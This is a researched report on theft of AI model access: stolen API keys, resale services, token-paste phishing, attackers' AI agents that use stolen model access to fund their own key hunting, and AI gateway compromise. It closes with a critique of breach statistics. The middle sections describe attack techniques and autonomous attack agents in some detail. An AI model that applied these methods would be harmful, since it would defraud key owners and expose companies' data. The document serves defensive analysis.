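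One attacker avoided controls with a technique Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker created a service account in the victim's cloud, used it briefly, deleted it and created another, while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost of the calls. If a defender blocked one account, the attacker would already have moved to the next. To stop this, the company has to remove the original credential's permission to create accounts, which it should probably never have had.

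Some intruders also created hidden accounts and added their own login keys so they could come back, and one disguised an account as an internal billing tool, according to Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*. They also searched code, logs and databases for more credentials. A company that treats the theft as a billing problem and only replaces the model key may therefore leave the intruder with access to its systems.

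### Unlimited access for $60 a month

Google found that criminals were specialising. Some broke in and collected access, while others ran "LLM mixers", Google's term for services that pool stolen keys and resell their use. A mixer works like the reverse proxies of 2024, so its customers never see the keys. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, notes that the technique is not new but the market around it seems to be maturing.

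One mixer, Jet Night, sold what it described as unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. It left one victim with almost $1 million in model costs. Covering $1 million at that price would take about 16,700 monthly subscriptions. Jet Night acknowledged outages on its public channel, which Google thinks happened when victims noticed the misuse and revoked their keys.

Google also reported that an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. Heaton links the calls to Jet Night, and Antipov puts the calls, Jet Night and the bill in the same case, but Sugue gives the calls and the bill as separate examples. None of them states that the bill built up during those eight hours, and it could have accumulated over weeks. The accounts therefore do not support a figure of about $2 a call, which comes from dividing the bill by the number of calls.

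The calls averaged about 17 a second for eight hours, roughly three times the rate of the biggest burst that Sysdig recorded in July 2024. That rate could come from a subscription service with many customers, or from a few customers running agents, which call a model repeatedly without a person typing.

Resellers can also offer cheap access without stealing keys. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes one that claims to keep prices low by using the free credits that AI companies give to start-ups, worth up to $350,000 from Google and up to $100,000 from Anthropic. According to Okta, criminals use bots to register fake accounts and pool the credits. The loss then falls on the AI company rather than on a business whose key was stolen. Okta also found that a second reseller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users, a figure its operators had accidentally left exposed.

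The average price of a traded AI account doubled in 2026, according to Techzine, a European technology news site. Higher demand could explain the increase, as could a shortage of working accounts if victims were cancelling them sooner.

Some intruders steal computing power instead of model access. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group linked to China, broke into companies' clouds and ran a freely downloadable model there. The victim pays for the machines, and no AI company can monitor the prompts because they don't pass through an AI company's systems.

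### A real login and a pasted token

An attacker Google calls UNC6993 got into one company through a misconfigured service account key and used it to reach a model. According to Antipov, the attacker also tried to create more keys, and the costs quickly passed $100,000. The same attacker ran a web page that collected tokens from people who had logged in correctly.

The page posed as a place to apply to join a group of AI users. It worked in three steps:

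1. The page sent the visitor to the AI service's real website, where the visitor logged in as usual, with a second factor if the account had one.
2. It told the visitor to copy a block of technical text from the real site and paste it into the application form.
3. The text contained the visitor's active access token, which the page passed to the attacker's server. The attacker could then use the account until the token stopped working.

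Google describes this as bypassing the password and multi-factor login. In fact the visitor had completed both.

Even a passkey would not have prevented this, because the login page was real. Google's advice after these cases included phishing-resistant multi-factor login, which would help against stolen passwords but not when someone pastes a token into a form. A token bound to a private key on the visitor's computer would have been useless to the attacker. For services that don't issue such tokens, Heaton suggests a rule that staff never paste a token into a web page.

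Unlike the consent phishing that Datadog demonstrated, this method needed no false application, so blocking unknown applications would not have stopped it. It did require more of the victim, who had to copy a block of code, an unusual step for joining a users' group. The number of people who did so is unknown.

### Agents take over the search

Thieves who resell model access need a steady supply of keys, because victims cancel the stolen ones. Searching for keys is repetitive, and during 2026 attackers increasingly gave the work to AI agents. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use.

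On 8 September Google published a case in which a criminal's AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud, then built the system there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents. The agents scanned for targets and collected credentials by following prepared playbooks. They also fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator.

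"Thousands" of credentials in under six hours means at least 2,000, so the agents took at least one every 11 seconds on average. The credentials belonged to third parties and were not only keys to AI models. A person had done the first break-in and decided what the agents should look for, so the agents were autonomous only during the six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that criminals would gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to".

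Microsoft reported on 5 November that attackers were using agents to search GitHub for exposed secrets, particularly keys for AI services. In one case in Heaton's account of that report, an agent went from searching for a secret to copying data out of the victim's cloud key store within five minutes. A key store holds a company's other credentials, so one leaked key gave access to many. Microsoft stressed that the owner of an exposed key must replace it, not just delete it from the code. Demir and colleagues had found that owners commonly only delete the key.

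### Stolen keys that pay for the search

Amazon runs a worldwide network of honeypots, or decoy systems, called MadPot. According to Moses, who writes for Amazon's security blog, some decoys imitating AI services received requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026 from agents running on a tool called ARTEX. ARTEX is free, open-source software for penetration testing (attacking a company's systems with its permission to find weak points), but criminals were using it without permission.

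The requests contained the agents' own notes on the campaigns because a model retains nothing between requests, so the software around it sends the goal, the results so far and the next question each time. When criminals pointed their agents at a decoy, believing it was a model they could use for free, the agents sent Amazon everything they would have sent to a real model.

According to the notes, the agents in the largest campaign stole keys to AI models and used the stolen access to run themselves while they looked for more keys. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the same cycle. The agents graded each key by whether it worked and what it could reach. They gave a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because its owner might have cancelled it or another thief might be using it.

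The supply of exposed keys limits how far such a loop can grow, although in theory it could grow by itself if each batch of keys were used to run a bigger search. More agents searching the same public code will mostly find the same keys, and each thief who drains a key makes it less useful to the next.

The loop may also be less common than Amazon's sample suggests. A decoy that poses as a free AI service attracts operators who want a model without paying, and would miss those who pay. Many apparently do pay, or at least use cheap models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on the same day as Amazon's report, 13 November, states that ARTEX can run on models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers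 examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' low cost and ability, and to the absence of visible safeguards when the user presents an attack as a penetration test.

ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Its developer, who had intended it for authorised testing, withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version also exists. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The number of criminal users could be lower, because some panels may belong to legitimate testers and one person can run several, or higher, because the count misses panels behind firewalls.

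The FBI dates the malicious use to at least August. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a company. Attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. In another campaign, they compromised customers of ConnectWise, a cloud backup service, and so gained access to more than 2,250 further client accounts.

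*ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) relays findings on similar thefts from the security firm Check Point. Software makers use signing certificates to show that a program comes from them, so a stolen certificate allows identity spoofing. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes a related tool, AntiFox, that attackers used to search for Amazon cloud credentials.

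### Why thieves want AI gateways

The agents that Amazon watched concentrated on AI gateways. A company that uses several providers often puts a gateway between its programs and the models. If Halden used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it could store all three keys in a gateway and give its office assistant a separate key that works only there. A developer who accidentally published the assistant's key would not expose the provider keys, and Halden could cancel the assistant's key or limit its spending in one place.

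But an intruder who takes over the gateway can use all three accounts at once. Depending on how Halden has set it up, the intruder may also be able to create new gateway keys, raise the spending limits and read the prompts that pass through, including the customer emails in them. Drift was similarly valuable to a thief because it held tokens for hundreds of companies.

A gateway is also convenient for a reseller because it already does what a mixer does. Someone who controls a company's gateway could issue keys to their own customers without building anything. The provider would see the calls arrive from the company's own server, so restricting the provider keys to approved addresses, which stops most thieves, would not help.

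Attackers have tried at least three ways into LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. The simplest is to try default administrator logins, which work only if the owner never changed them. According to Heaton, the ARTEX agents tried such logins, including the master key that appears in LiteLLM's setup.

Google reported a second way, a flaw in LiteLLM itself (CVE-2026-40217). Antipov writes that it let someone with limited access become an administrator. An update fixed the flaw, but a company that had not installed it might have every provider key stolen through its least trusted user's account.

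The third way was to tamper with the software before companies installed it. A criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in widely used open-source packages and projects, some of them connected with LiteLLM, according to Secure Blink's *google discovers ai engineered zero day exploit bypassing security stacks*. The code collected Amazon keys and GitHub tokens from the machines programmers use to build software. Changing the default login would not have helped, because the victim installed the malicious version in the normal way.

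Google expects more of this as companies connect better models and agents to their systems. Google sells cloud security, which may bias its forecast, but thieves do have a clear incentive. Controlling a gateway gives a thief access to every account the company uses, while stealing one program's model key gives access to only one account, with whatever limits it has.

### New methods, or the same ones faster

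Much of this was not new. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes stealing model access as a new, AI-oriented version of an old technique, stealing computing power. By late 2024, criminals were already collecting keys from public code, testing them quietly, and selling their use through proxies. Agents had also appeared before ARTEX. Sysdig analysed a November 2025 intrusion in which the attacker found Amazon credentials in publicly readable storage, used AI to explore the victim's cloud and write malicious code, took over 19 identities, and ran up charges on Bedrock.

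Established hacking groups seem to have used the new tools in a similar way. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six of them, including Salt Typhoon and Storm-0940, and states that they used ARTEX to speed up their existing work, such as mapping networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. Storm-0940 is aligned with the Chinese state, according to *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), and already knew how to break into systems without an AI tool.

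The speed still changes which defences are worth having. Suppose Halden's monitoring software detects a leaked key within a minute and sends an alert, which an administrator reads after 20 minutes. That would usually have been soon enough against a thief who collected keys by hand and sorted them in the evening, but 15 minutes too late in Microsoft's five-minute case. Halden could have the software disable the key automatically, at the risk of stopping its own assistant by mistake. It could also rely on measures that need no reaction and so work equally well however fast the thief is, such as an address restriction or permissions that exclude the key store.

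Fast agents are also easier to notice. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for Google's cloud security company Wiz, describe the attacks as noisy, and the FBI likewise says ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that may set off alarms. A careful human intruder might make a few dozen requests over days, while an agent tries hundreds in minutes. This helps companies whose software can respond automatically, but the FBI warns that an agent may finish before a person responds.

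The number of attackers may matter more than the speed of each one. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. McCarthy and Ramati reported explosive growth in successful attacks by agents in November 2026. They sell software that detects such attacks, and detected cases can rise partly because people are looking harder for them. Even so, a free tool that needs only a written goal and a cheap model would probably attract new attackers, who can try keys that earlier thieves didn't have time to test.

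Two developments were new in kind. The change to Google's keys turned existing strings, which developers had published on official advice, into credentials. Agents that use stolen keys to pay for their own model use also had no close precedent. A thief in 2024 could sell model access or chat with the model, but could not easily use it to steal more. Hultquist argued, in comments that Sugue reports, that securing models would protect other companies from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The argument is sound where thieves depend on stolen access, but weaker for the many ARTEX users who run DeepSeek's models, which are cheap enough for an attacker to buy access.

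## How often such breaches occur: the counts of 2025 and 2026

To decide how much to spend on defending its AI systems, a company needs to know how often attacks succeed, but no published figure measures this directly. The available figures measure exposed credentials, attempted intrusions, breaches that companies report, and money lost.

A single mistake can add to all four counts. Suppose a developer at Halden Freight publishes a file containing three keys. Automated scanners try them 400 times before Halden cancels them, and one thief uses the model key to run up a $5,000 bill. That makes three exposed credentials, 400 attempts, one breach and a $5,000 loss. If Halden had cancelled the keys just before the thief arrived, the numbers of exposures and attempts would be about the same, but there would have been no breach.

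The source of a count also matters, because many of the largest numbers come from firms that sell protection against what they counted. Kenney and colleagues complain that security vendors often mix up companies' disclosures of incidents, vendors' own measurements and peer-reviewed research.

### Keys that anyone can find

The biggest count of exposed credentials comes from GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets (keys, tokens and passwords) in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024.

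GitGuardian reports that commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, also rose by 43%, while secrets of all kinds rose by 34%. Secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6%, but AI-service secrets per commit rose by about 27%. The most likely reason for the rise is that more developers were using AI services and so had keys to leak, which could happen without developers becoming more careless.

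This count covers strings that software recognised as secrets, some of which may no longer work. In MCP configuration files, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, were valid. Its summary doesn't give a rate for the larger group of AI-service secrets. If the rate were the same, about 112,000 of them would have worked, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Testing also misses some working credentials, because 46% of critical secrets, according to GitGuardian, are of kinds that nobody can check automatically, such as a password with no sign of which system it opens.

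Valid secrets can keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Scanning tools can flag many more secrets than there are working keys. A *Docker image* packages software with everything needed to run it, sometimes including the developer's keys. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) reports that a scanning tool flagged at least one secret in 76.9% of images. The researchers examined 1,100 of the matches and judged only three to be plausible live credentials. Most matches in such scans are example keys, test data or material that was already public.

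Demir and colleagues had the same problem with websites. Their software flagged about two million strings, of which 1,748 worked. Most of the false matches came from the pattern for GitHub tokens, which also fits many harmless identifiers. OpenAI's keys are more distinctive, and 18% of the 1,037 candidates worked. The rest looked like real but cancelled keys.

Unlike GitGuardian's total, this study's count can be expressed as a useful rate. About one in 36,000 of the websites examined, or 256 in all, had a working OpenAI key. The true share of websites exposing AI keys is probably higher, because the researchers checked only home pages and OpenAI was the only specialist AI company among the 14 services they tested.

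AI applications leak tokens more often than ordinary websites. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms, and found 3,418 different tokens written into 4,846 of them (0.5%). Some tokens appeared in more than one application because developers reused their own or built on packaged software that already contained one. An official application from the hosting company Replicate contained a token for the company's own Hugging Face account, and the same token appeared in 76 other applications.

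The researchers also looked for applications that wrote secrets to logs anyone could read. Their software flagged 936 applications, and when they checked 500 of these by hand, they confirmed leaks in 94. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would have a real leak. Some of the others had logged only the first few characters of a key. Several of the researchers work for QI-ANXIN, a Chinese security company, but they published the error rate, which lowers their count.

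AI agents can also publish keys. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post. In about 483,000 posts and comments from a nine-day period, they found 572 strings that matched patterns for API keys. They didn't test whether any of the strings worked, and an agent can easily invent a realistic key or repeat one from a tutorial.

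Two other searches looked mainly for serious leaks. According to Techzine, the security company Flare found 10,456 Docker images with exposed keys in November 2025. The images contained almost 4,000 keys for AI models, and Flare traced leaks to 101 companies. *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a scan of 7.25 million projects on Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub. At most about 0.36% of the projects contained a working credential.

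These totals cannot be added together, because the same key may appear in a GitHub project, a Docker image and a web page. They also cover only public places. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An intruder inside a company is therefore much more likely to find a secret in any given repository than an outsider searching public code.

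### From a published key to its first use

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University tested what happens to a key after it leaks (Markovic, 2026, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*). Over four months they published 300 copies of nginx, a common web server program, on eight public sites for Docker images. Each copy contained keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't advertise the images.

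The first 100 went to Docker Hub. Bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute, 93% within five minutes and all of them within 15, with the fastest taking 7.86 seconds. Docker Hub's download counter runs five or six minutes late, so an owner watching it would usually have learned of the download only after a bot had used the key.

The Amazon keys were used in over 140,000 calls from more than 5,000 network addresses. One person can rent many addresses, so there may have been fewer thieves than addresses. About half of the addresses were used only to ask Amazon whose account a key belonged to.

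Thieves treated the AI keys differently. They used the OpenAI keys in short bursts after each image appeared, then left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last image, someone sent 143 requests through one key in less than a day and emptied the account. Those requests contained over 18 million tokens of input, or about 126,000 each. Each was roughly the length of a novel, so the user was probably running software that sends long documents or histories. Thieves used up the Claude keys' whole balance in a single day.

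The researchers speculate that thieves tested the keys, then left them unused until they sold them. This would fit the resale market that Google described in November 2026, though the experiment didn't record a sale.

Because the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts held money, the experiment recorded successful thefts as well as attempts. It is strong evidence that a thief will find and use a working key in a new public Docker image, usually before the owner can react. It didn't measure how many companies publish such keys, or how quickly thieves find keys in less convenient places, such as an old web page.

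In the second round, the researchers gave some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys narrow permissions. Nobody used these restricted keys to generate text, and the researchers concluded that the scanners could identify them. This is encouraging for companies that limit their model keys, but the thieves also had unrestricted keys to choose from and might work harder on restricted ones if they found no others.

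### What Amazon's decoys counted

Amazon's MadPot decoys recorded far more attacks of another kind, attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that these attempts rose from about 680,000 in one quarter to 6.2 million. The targets included AI gateways, MCP servers and machines that companies use to run their own models. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) gives the starting figure as 689,000 and dates the rise from the first quarter of 2026 to the third.

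*Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) describes this as a rise of about 800% in six months, which means nine times as many attempts, but not necessarily nine times as many attackers or breached companies. The same people may have switched to automated tools; the free attack tool ARTEX appeared in July, at the start of the third quarter. Amazon may also have added decoys, and attackers had more published flaws to try. A count of attempts per decoy, or of separate attackers, would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of the three articles gives one.

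林 describes an AI agent that carried out 94 operations on a decoy MCP server in 12.7 minutes. The agent tried to obtain a key for Amazon's model service and tried five ways of removing test data.

Amazon also found that the median time before an attack on an AI flaw reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. This measurement is harder for one busy attacker to distort, because only the first request to each decoy affects it. A company that puts an AI server online and waits until the next morning to secure it is therefore taking a much greater risk than it would have two years earlier.

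Decoys can show how much interest attackers have, but they are a poor measure of how often attacks succeed, because their owners make them easy to find and attack and have nobody on duty to stop an intruder. A real server with the latest updates might refuse all of the same requests. Pillar Security's 35,000 recorded sessions and the decoy credentials taken by the scanner using the false name GrokBot have the same limitation.

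A decoy's design also determines what it can record. *OllamaDrama* (2026), an academic study that used decoy AI servers, observed attackers trying to obtain credentials, in some cases by prompt injection. It found no attempts to gain higher privileges, but acknowledges that attackers had limited opportunity because the study's design prevented them from using the credentials. And no decoy server would record malicious instructions emailed to a particular company's assistant.

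### IBM's two surveys

The best-known figures for completed breaches come from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. IBM, which sells security software, pays for the study and analyses the results.

IBM (2025), the first edition of the study to include questions on the subject, reported that 13% of 600 organisations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications. It covered breaches from March 2024 to February 2025. IBM (2026), which covered breaches from March 2025 to February 2026, put the share at more than 20% of 602 organisations.

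The study measures what breaches cost, so both samples include only organisations that had already suffered a data breach. The figures are therefore shares of breached organisations, not of all organisations. If 10% of all companies had a breach in a year, and 20% of those companies had one involving AI systems, the rate among all companies would be 2%. IBM's 2026 headline, that more than 20% of "organizations" reported such a breach, omits the fact that the sample included only breached organisations.

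The numbers of organisations are also fairly small:

- 2025: 13% of 600 = 78 organisations
- 2026: 20% of 602 = about 120 organisations

Organisations that agree to answer detailed questions about a breach are probably not a random sample of all breached organisations. If they were, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 10% to 16% for 2025 and 17% to 23% for 2026. The interval for the increase of seven percentage points would be about three to 11 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. These intervals don't account for bias in which organisations agreed to answer.

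Better detection could explain some of the rise. In 2025, another 8% of organisations, or 48, didn't know whether they had suffered a breach of this kind. If all of them had, the 2025 figure would have been 21%, about the same as in 2026. That is an extreme assumption, but some of them may well have been breached. Companies also had more AI systems to attack by 2026. IBM also changed the wording of its announcements, from breaches "of" AI models or applications to a breach "targeting" them, which could include less damaging attacks.

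Only some of these breaches involved the kinds of access that let an outsider use a model. In 2026, IBM named compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins as the cause in 27% of them, and badly configured cloud systems in another 27%. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) puts these causes together at about one in five, which doesn't match IBM's announcement. The API, application and plug-in breaches affected about 32 organisations. Some may have lost a key to a model endpoint, and others may have installed a faulty plug-in without losing any credential, but IBM's announcement doesn't separate these cases.

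### Is the risk 7.7 times higher without access controls?

In IBM's most quoted finding, nearly all the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. The share was 97% in 2025 (about 76 of 78 organisations) and 92% in 2026 (about 110 of 120). The apparent improvement could be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap, running from about 91% to 99% for 2025 and from about 86% to 96% for 2026.

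A figure of 92% sounds damning, but it means little without a comparison. If 92% of the organisations that escaped an AI breach also lacked the controls, having them would have made no visible difference. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) provides a possible comparison: just 40% of all the organisations reported using any access controls on AI models and data. Suppose, then, that the other 60% had none. For every 1,000 organisations like those in the study, the figures would be:

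| | AI breach | No AI breach | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 184 | 416 | 600 | 30.7% |
| With controls | 16 | 384 | 400 | 4.0% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20.0% |

The 184 organisations are 92% of the 200 that had an AI breach. The risk is about 7.7 times as high without controls (30.7% divided by 4.0%). This ratio would be the same if the overall breach rate were 10% or 30%, because changing that rate multiplies both rows by the same factor.

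The calculation depends heavily on the 8% that had both proper controls and an AI breach, which is only about ten organisations in the actual sample. Sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from about four to 14.

A more serious problem is that the two percentages may answer different questions. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, while the 40% used controls "at all". An organisation with one weak password on its AI system would have a control, but perhaps not a proper one. It would then count as protected in one figure and unprotected in the other. The share of all organisations without *proper* controls must be at least as high as the share without any, and the ratio falls quickly as it rises:

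- 60% without proper controls: 7.7 times the risk
- 80% without: 2.9 times
- 90% without: 1.3 times
- 92% without: no difference

IBM's 2025 announcement describes the same 97% as "lacking proper AI access controls" in the headline and "not having AI access controls in place" in the text, so it is unclear whether they had inadequate controls or none.

The ratio could also be too low, because some of the 60% may have had no AI systems to control or breach. Excluding them would raise the risk among the remaining organisations without controls, and therefore raise the ratio.

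Even a reliable ratio wouldn't prove that missing controls caused the breaches. Organisations that control access to their AI systems probably also install updates sooner, train their staff better and employ more security specialists, any of which could explain some of the difference. In hindsight, a security manager who has just dealt with a break-in may also be more likely to call the old controls inadequate than one whose identical controls nobody has tested. And because the study includes only breached organisations, it leaves out those whose controls prevented every breach.

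The case for access controls is stronger when it rests on how the attacks work. A server that requires no credential is open to any stranger who finds it, and a login would keep most of them out. How the attacks work also shows the limits of these controls, since EchoLeak passed every access check that Microsoft had.

### Verizon's breaches and Sophos's survey

A much larger 2026 report by Verizon, which sells network and security services, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR*. Attackers began by abusing credentials in 13% of cases and by exploiting a software flaw in 31%. Verizon (2026) notes that flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the main way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

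A change of method accounts for part of the fall, so the result may overstate how much less important stolen credentials have become. Verizon moved pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's cooperation, into its own category. If a caller persuaded a help desk to reset a password, Verizon might once have counted the breach as credential abuse and might now count it as pretexting.

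The 13% also covers only the first step of each breach. In the LLMjacking case that Sysdig reported in 2024, the attackers got in through an old website flaw but needed stolen cloud credentials to use the model. A count of first steps would put this case under software flaws and leave out the stolen credentials.

Neither Verizon's announcement nor Security Point Break's article gives a separate figure for model endpoints. The 13% includes both employees' passwords and any API keys and tokens the investigators recorded. Some thefts of model access may not appear among the breaches, since a thief can run up a large bill without taking any data. Verizon's data come from 2025, before ARTEX was available.

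Verizon's figure for outside suppliers may be more relevant to companies with AI assistants. An outside supplier was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Drift's customers took this kind of risk when they gave it tokens, though the figure covers all kinds of suppliers.

Sophos, which sells security software and monitoring, came closer to asking a general group of companies whether they had suffered a breach, which neither IBM nor Verizon did. *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,000 IT and security managers in 17 countries, at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. It reports that 71% had at least one "identity-related security breach" in the previous year, meaning an attack that involved credentials or accounts.

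Most people would not call many of these breaches. Of the 3,545 organisations affected, 85% said they had stopped their most significant attack before it did any damage. The survey therefore gives a series of much smaller numbers:

- 3,545 of 5,000 reported an identity breach (71%)
- 510 of 5,000 failed to stop the most significant one (10%)
- about 207 of 5,000 failed to stop it and blamed weak management of programs' credentials (4%)

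Sophos reports the last of these as 41%, because it divides by the 510 organisations that failed to stop the attack. Its examples of weak management include API keys left in code and old service accounts that were never removed. Respondents could choose several causes, and most of the credentials probably had nothing to do with AI. The 4% is still one of the more useful figures, because Sophos surveyed organisations whether or not they had been breached. It suggests that damaging attacks involving programs' credentials are fairly common, but far less common than 71% or 41% would imply.

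Sophos also misstates one of its own results. It found that 19.4% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees failed to stop their most significant attack, compared with 11.3% of those with 1,001 to 3,000. The smaller organisations were therefore 72% more likely to fail and about 9% less likely to succeed, but Sophos says they were 72% less likely to detect an attack.

### What the losses measure

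The financial loss from a stolen model key is unusually easy to measure because the provider counts every token. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that in March 2026 thieves used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They consumed about $600,000 of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks.

METR wasn't paying for those tokens, so the $600,000 is the value of what the thieves used, not what METR lost. The charges of up to $1 million that Google found in its 2026 cases may also overstate the victims' losses, since a provider may later cancel part of a bill. A provider that sells model use at a profit also spends less than a dollar to supply each dollar's worth that is stolen.

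IBM's averages are much higher because they cover whole data breaches. According to Joos, incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million in the 2026 study, compared with $4.70 million for the others and $4.99 million overall. If every breach belongs to one of the two groups, about 46% must have involved AI for the averages to fit together:

- 46% × $5.33 million + 54% × $4.70 million = $4.99 million

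That is more than twice the share of organisations that reported a breach of AI models or applications, unless the figure IBM gives as "more than 20%" is actually much higher. "Involving AI" must therefore include other breaches, perhaps those in which the attackers used AI, so the $5.33 million figure does not measure the specific cost of a hijacked assistant or a stolen model key.

The cost figures also change as people repeat them. Security Management gives $6 million as the average cost of all breaches, but IBM's announcement gives it as the average for malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI.

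### The counts that do not exist

There is no reliable count of companies that have lost data through prompt injection. IBM's announcement gives figures for compromised APIs and badly configured clouds but none for injection, and Verizon's has no category for it. Victims may not be able to tell that an injection occurred, because the logs would show only an authorised assistant at work. Someone would have to find the malicious email and connect it to the assistant's actions before the company could report the breach as prompt injection.

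Searching text for attacks doesn't show how often breaches occur. Zhang and colleagues used text patterns to search Moltbook for attacks and labelled 3.7% of the 15,915 matches, or about 590, as prompt injection. But their leading example is a post that describes a flaw in the site's voting system and includes code for exploiting it. That isn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Even a correctly labelled post is only an attempt, and to count successes the researchers would have needed to see what each agent did after reading it.

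A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of companies whose assistants can read outside email and reach private data. That number has been growing quickly, so breaches could rise even if each assistant were no more dangerous. AI companies could provide much of the missing data on stolen keys. OpenAI, for example, knows how many of its keys are active and how many it cancels after signs of theft. If it published both numbers each quarter, anyone could calculate a rate for the thefts it detects.

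Reporting laws cover only some of these breaches. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires companies to report many breaches of personal data to a regulator. Halden would probably have to report the loss of its customer table, whether the thief used a stolen token or a deceptive email. But if a stranger only used its model key to chat at Halden's expense, the breach might involve no personal data, and Halden would then have nothing to report under that law.

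Without such a duty, the public hears mainly from victims who choose to speak and from security firms describing their customers' cases. The theft from METR took place in March 2026, and Woollacott's article appeared on 2 September. A company that quietly paid the bill and replaced the key that March would not appear in any of these counts, unless a survey happened to include it.
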